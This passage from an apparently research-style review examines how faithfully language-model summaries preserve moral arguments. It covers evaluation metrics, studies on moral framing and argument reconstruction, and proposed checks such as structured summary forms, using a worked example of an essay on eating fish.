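| Word overlap with a reference summary | No | No | No |
| Questions about short facts | No | No | No |
| Entailment | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The certainty judge used by Belem and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| The coding scheme used by Peters and Chin-Yee | No | Yes | Perhaps |
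| A model judge told to compare all three | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

If the reference summary is "Fish probably feel pain, so most people in rich countries have some reason to stop eating fish," seven of the nine words in Summary C match it. A question-answering metric might use the question "What should people stop eating?", and both texts would give the answer "fish."

Claim-based scores depend on how strict the checker is. Summary C makes two claims, "fish feel pain" and "people should stop eating fish". If the checker treats "probably" and "some reason" as part of the source's claims, neither claim in the summary is supported and precision is 0%. If the checker accepts a rough match, precision is 100%. Coverage is low in both cases, at 0% or 25%, but low coverage wouldn't help identify an unfaithful summary of a long book, because any short summary of one has low coverage.

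A model judge may not reliably assess the force of a moral claim. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) is about how words such as "must" and "have to" affect models' judgments of what is obligatory. Replacing these words with weaker ones such as "recommend" did not correct the bias and could make a sentence seem less binding than it was. A judge with this bias might be swayed by a "must" in a view the author mentions only to reject.

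Summary C is invented, and models may tend to err in the other direction. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted words of obligation in text by people and by models, including short stories, student essays and answers to requests for personal advice. The models used these words less than people did in every comparison, and the difference was largest for "should", "have to" and "had to". If models do the same in summaries, they might turn a duty into a suggestion more often than the reverse. But the study is an unreviewed preprint, it didn't test summaries, and it counted words without checking their meaning in context.

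### Keeping the moral wording

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* is the closest study of moral content in summaries, though it examines words rather than arguments. In its main example, a journalist quotes campaign groups (NGOs) condemning a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but doesn't convey how harsh the criticism was.

The study used 400 news articles of about 25 sentences each. Annotators had labelled each event word as moral or neutral, and about a fifth were moral. Three models summarised 60 of the articles in at most 200 words each, using five prompts. The researchers chose Llama 3 70B for the human ratings because it scored best on automatic metrics. The table gives its results.

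| Prompt | Marked moral words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words first, then keep them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep these words (a trained classifier's list) | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Keep these words (the annotators' list) | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

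For each article, two crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved each passage. Eight experts in media and communication rated whole summaries of 24 of the articles.

The experts rated the plain prompt clearly lowest, but with only 24 articles, the differences between the other four are too small to be reliable. The crowd rated only the two prompts with a ready-made list above the plain one, by 0.18 and 0.25 points. Keeping more of the marked words did not always raise ratings, and the prompt with the annotators' list kept the most but was rated lower than the one with the classifier's list.

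The crowd's ratings did not correlate significantly with either of two factual-consistency metrics or with the number of moral words kept, so none of these measures can replace a reader's judgment of moral framing.

When the experts explained their preferences, they said the model had added moral framing to a neutral passage in 2.6% of explanations for the plain summaries, 14.3% when the prompt asked the model to preserve the framing, and 23.4% when the model itself listed the moral words. Asking a model to keep moral content can therefore lead it to add some.

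These results apply only partly to moral essays. A summary could keep "suffering", "justification" and "duty" and still reverse the author's conclusion. The fish essay also states its conclusion in mild words such as "some reason", which a list of morally charged words would probably omit.

### Reconstructing the argument

Argument reconstruction means listing an argument's premises and conclusion, including premises the author left unstated. A model that does this badly will probably summarise arguments badly too.

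*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on three articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The articles cover theories that judge acts mainly by their results (consequentialism), by duties and rights (deontology), and by the character they express (virtue ethics). A model extracted arguments from the articles for an answer key, and reviewers rejected about a third of the arguments. Each question gave the tested model an argument's premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave the conclusion and asked for the premises. In most conditions, the model also received the relevant passage.

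The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. Much of the shortfall came from the answer format. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had one, and they lost points for splitting a two-part conclusion in half. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on the premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66. There is no human baseline, and the model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a person (a kappa of 0.52), so the scores are not enough to judge whether models are good or bad at this.

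When the researchers removed the passage and left only the premises, most scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The models seem to have learned these arguments in training. A model summarising an unusual version of a famous argument could therefore give the textbook version instead, though the researchers didn't test that.

One passage explains how some consequentialists could hold that lying is wrong "in the absence of defeating factors", meaning unless something more important overrides it. The answer key keeps this condition in a premise but drops it from the conclusion, which calls deception and promise-breaking wrong even when they cause no pain. A later prompt also told models to remove phrases such as "critics argue that", and this raised most models' scores. That is reasonable for testing logic, but doing so in a summary would hide whose view it was reporting.

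A logic check should catch the missing condition, because premises with an exception don't imply a conclusion without one. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built such a check into a program that reconstructs arguments:

1. A model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. A model writes out the premises and the conclusion, including unstated premises.
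3. A model translates them into formal logic, and a program called a SAT solver tests whether the premises imply the conclusion. If they do, the reconstruction is valid.
4. The solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.
5. A model translates the result back into English, and a model judge checks that the premises are accurate, that none are missing and that none are unnecessary.
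6. If a check fails, the program tries again with feedback.

Validity was a poor guide to faithfulness. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version of the program, built for peer reviewers' comments. All its reconstructions of those comments were valid, and people rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5. On more varied arguments, its reconstructions were still all valid, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred them to the new program's in only 21.4% of comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt produced valid reconstructions 80.8% of the time, and the judge preferred them to the new program's in 48.8% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ran the new program and may have favoured its own style, although its choices matched people's 89.5% of the time.

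Perfect validity also results partly from the program's design. Many arguments only make their conclusion likely, and for these the program adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which makes any argument valid.

The arguments averaged 269 words, so the program would first need a way to find the argument in a book. Even on the short fish essay, it might remove important statements. Statement 6 weakens the conclusion, so no proof of the conclusion would use it, and step 4 would delete it. Step 4 would also delete statement 5 unless the model wrote the exception into the conclusion. The result would be close to Summary A.

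### Whether summaries change moral conclusions

A search of recent preprints in October 2026 found no study that directly tests whether people reach a different moral conclusion from a summary than from the argument it summarises. The search didn't cover philosophy or psychology journals, where such a study might exist.

The closest method comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 300 management discussions of results from US companies' quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of investor calls. GPT-5.4-mini compressed each to 4–5% of its length. Two other models then read either the source or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad.

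The models changed their judgment of 31.5% of the reports. Some of that is noise, because they also changed their judgment of 7.0% of the reports when they read the full source again. For the calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

Lee and colleagues also split the reports into single facts and labelled each as a headline result, context or routine text. Context included caveats, comparisons and signals pointing the other way. It made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back restored the original judgment in 37% of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of routine or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so the missing context explains some but not most of the effect.

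The losses resemble those in Summary A, which keeps the main claim but omits the exception and the objection. But the readers in this study were models making judgments about companies. A summary may not change a person's settled views on eating animals, whatever it omits.

Some people change their moral judgments after reading a short text written by a model. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. After reading a model's counterargument, 32% reversed their judgment in one version and 37% in the other. These texts argued against the participant's view, which summaries usually don't do. The study also didn't compare them with counterarguments written by people. Experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues found smaller shifts from slanted summaries and accounts,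 but those experiments covered health and political topics.

### Comparing what readers conclude

The most direct check is to put the same questions to one group that knows the source and another that has read only the summary, as suggested earlier for the inquiry. For a moral essay, some questions should be about the author's view, such as whether she thinks people have a duty to stop eating fish and whether her conclusion applies to a family that lives by fishing. Others should be about the reader's own view. If the groups give different answers about the author's view, the summary has misreported the argument. If they differ only in their own views, the summary may be accurate but more or less persuasive than the essay.

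This check takes many hours of reading when the source is long. Suppose 70% of the people who read the source answer a question about the author correctly, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 60% among those who read the summary. At the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% risk of a false alarm), they need about 350 people in each group. The group reading the source would need about 250 hours in total for a 10,000-word essay, and about 7,400 hours for the 300,000-word record.

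Models could replace the readers, as they did for Lee and colleagues, but a model with the same tendencies as the summariser might miss its omissions. Lee and colleagues also reread the source, which shows how much of the difference is noise.

### Asking the author or an opponent

An author knows what she meant, so she would notice that Summary B leaves out her main principle. She might not object to Summary A, which makes her look more convincing. An opponent has the opposite interest and would notice the objection missing from A. A summary that both accept is unlikely to slant the argument much. Each could also refuse a fair summary, the author because it mentions her concession and the opponent because he dislikes the conclusion. A useful rule would let either of them object by citing a passage that the summary omits or distorts, but not reject the summary for being unconvincing.

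No test of this check turned up. The closest is the rating sheet in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), where people read a court opinion and nine summaries of it and judged whether each summary favoured one side. Neutral raters are easier to find than authors, many of whom have died or are too busy. But raters who haven't thought hard about an argument could easily miss that a summary left out a concession.

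### Requiring exceptions and objections

The easiest check is to have the model fill in a form with fields for the conclusion, its force, the premises, the exceptions, the objections the author accepts and whose view it is. A missing exception would then show up as an empty field. In *Gavel*, models recorded far more settlements when asked about them than when they wrote free-form summaries.

Lee and colleagues tried a milder version, telling the model to keep the caveat, comparison or opposing signal that each point needed. The share of reports with a changed judgment fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length. That was still three times the share that changed from rereading alone.

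An "Exceptions" field, like the "Dissenting views" heading mentioned earlier, could lead a model to make up an exception, so the form should allow "none stated" and require a quotation and page number for any exception it lists. The model still has to find the exception, which may be one sentence in the middle of a long book.

For a single argument, the full set of elements takes little space. This summary of the fish essay has 73 words:

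> The author argues that most people in rich countries have some reason, though perhaps no duty, to stop eating fish. The argument is that causing serious suffering needs a strong justification, that fish probably feel pain (though the evidence is disputed), and that these people can eat well without fish. The author exempts people who depend on fishing to live and accepts that the argument is much weaker if wild fish would otherwise die as painfully.

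It contains all eight claims. A 1,000-word summary could cover about a dozen arguments this way. For a book with fifty arguments, the writer would have to choose which to report, but could still include the exceptions to each one.

### Whether a summary has to be as persuasive as its source

One could object that a summary needs to report only the author's conclusion and the grounds for it, not reproduce the argument's persuasive balance. Readers can then judge the argument for themselves. In practice, a summary also can't be as persuasive as the original, because much of what convinces people in a 10,000-word essay is detail, such as examples, evidence and replies to doubts, and a 73-word summary has to cut nearly all of it.

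Trying to preserve persuasiveness could even do harm. Some essays persuade with loaded words or one vivid story, and a summary that had the same effect would manipulate its readers too. The news study warns that preserving moral framing can reinforce stereotypes, and it suggests showing readers a neutral summary beside one that keeps the framing.

The objection is correct that readers of the summary and of the essay don't have to end up equally convinced, but Summary A is still at fault. The author uses the exception and the conceded objection to state how far her conclusion goes, so leaving them out misreports her position whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Summary B has a similar fault, because its readers can't say why the author thinks anyone has a reason to stop.

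A better standard is whether a reader of the summary could answer four questions as the author would: what the conclusion is, how strong it is, whom it covers and what would weaken it. Someone sorting a thousand essays by topic needs only a description like "an essay on whether eating fish is wrong", which can't misreport the conclusion because it doesn't state one. Summary C is about as short, but it misstates the author's verdict.
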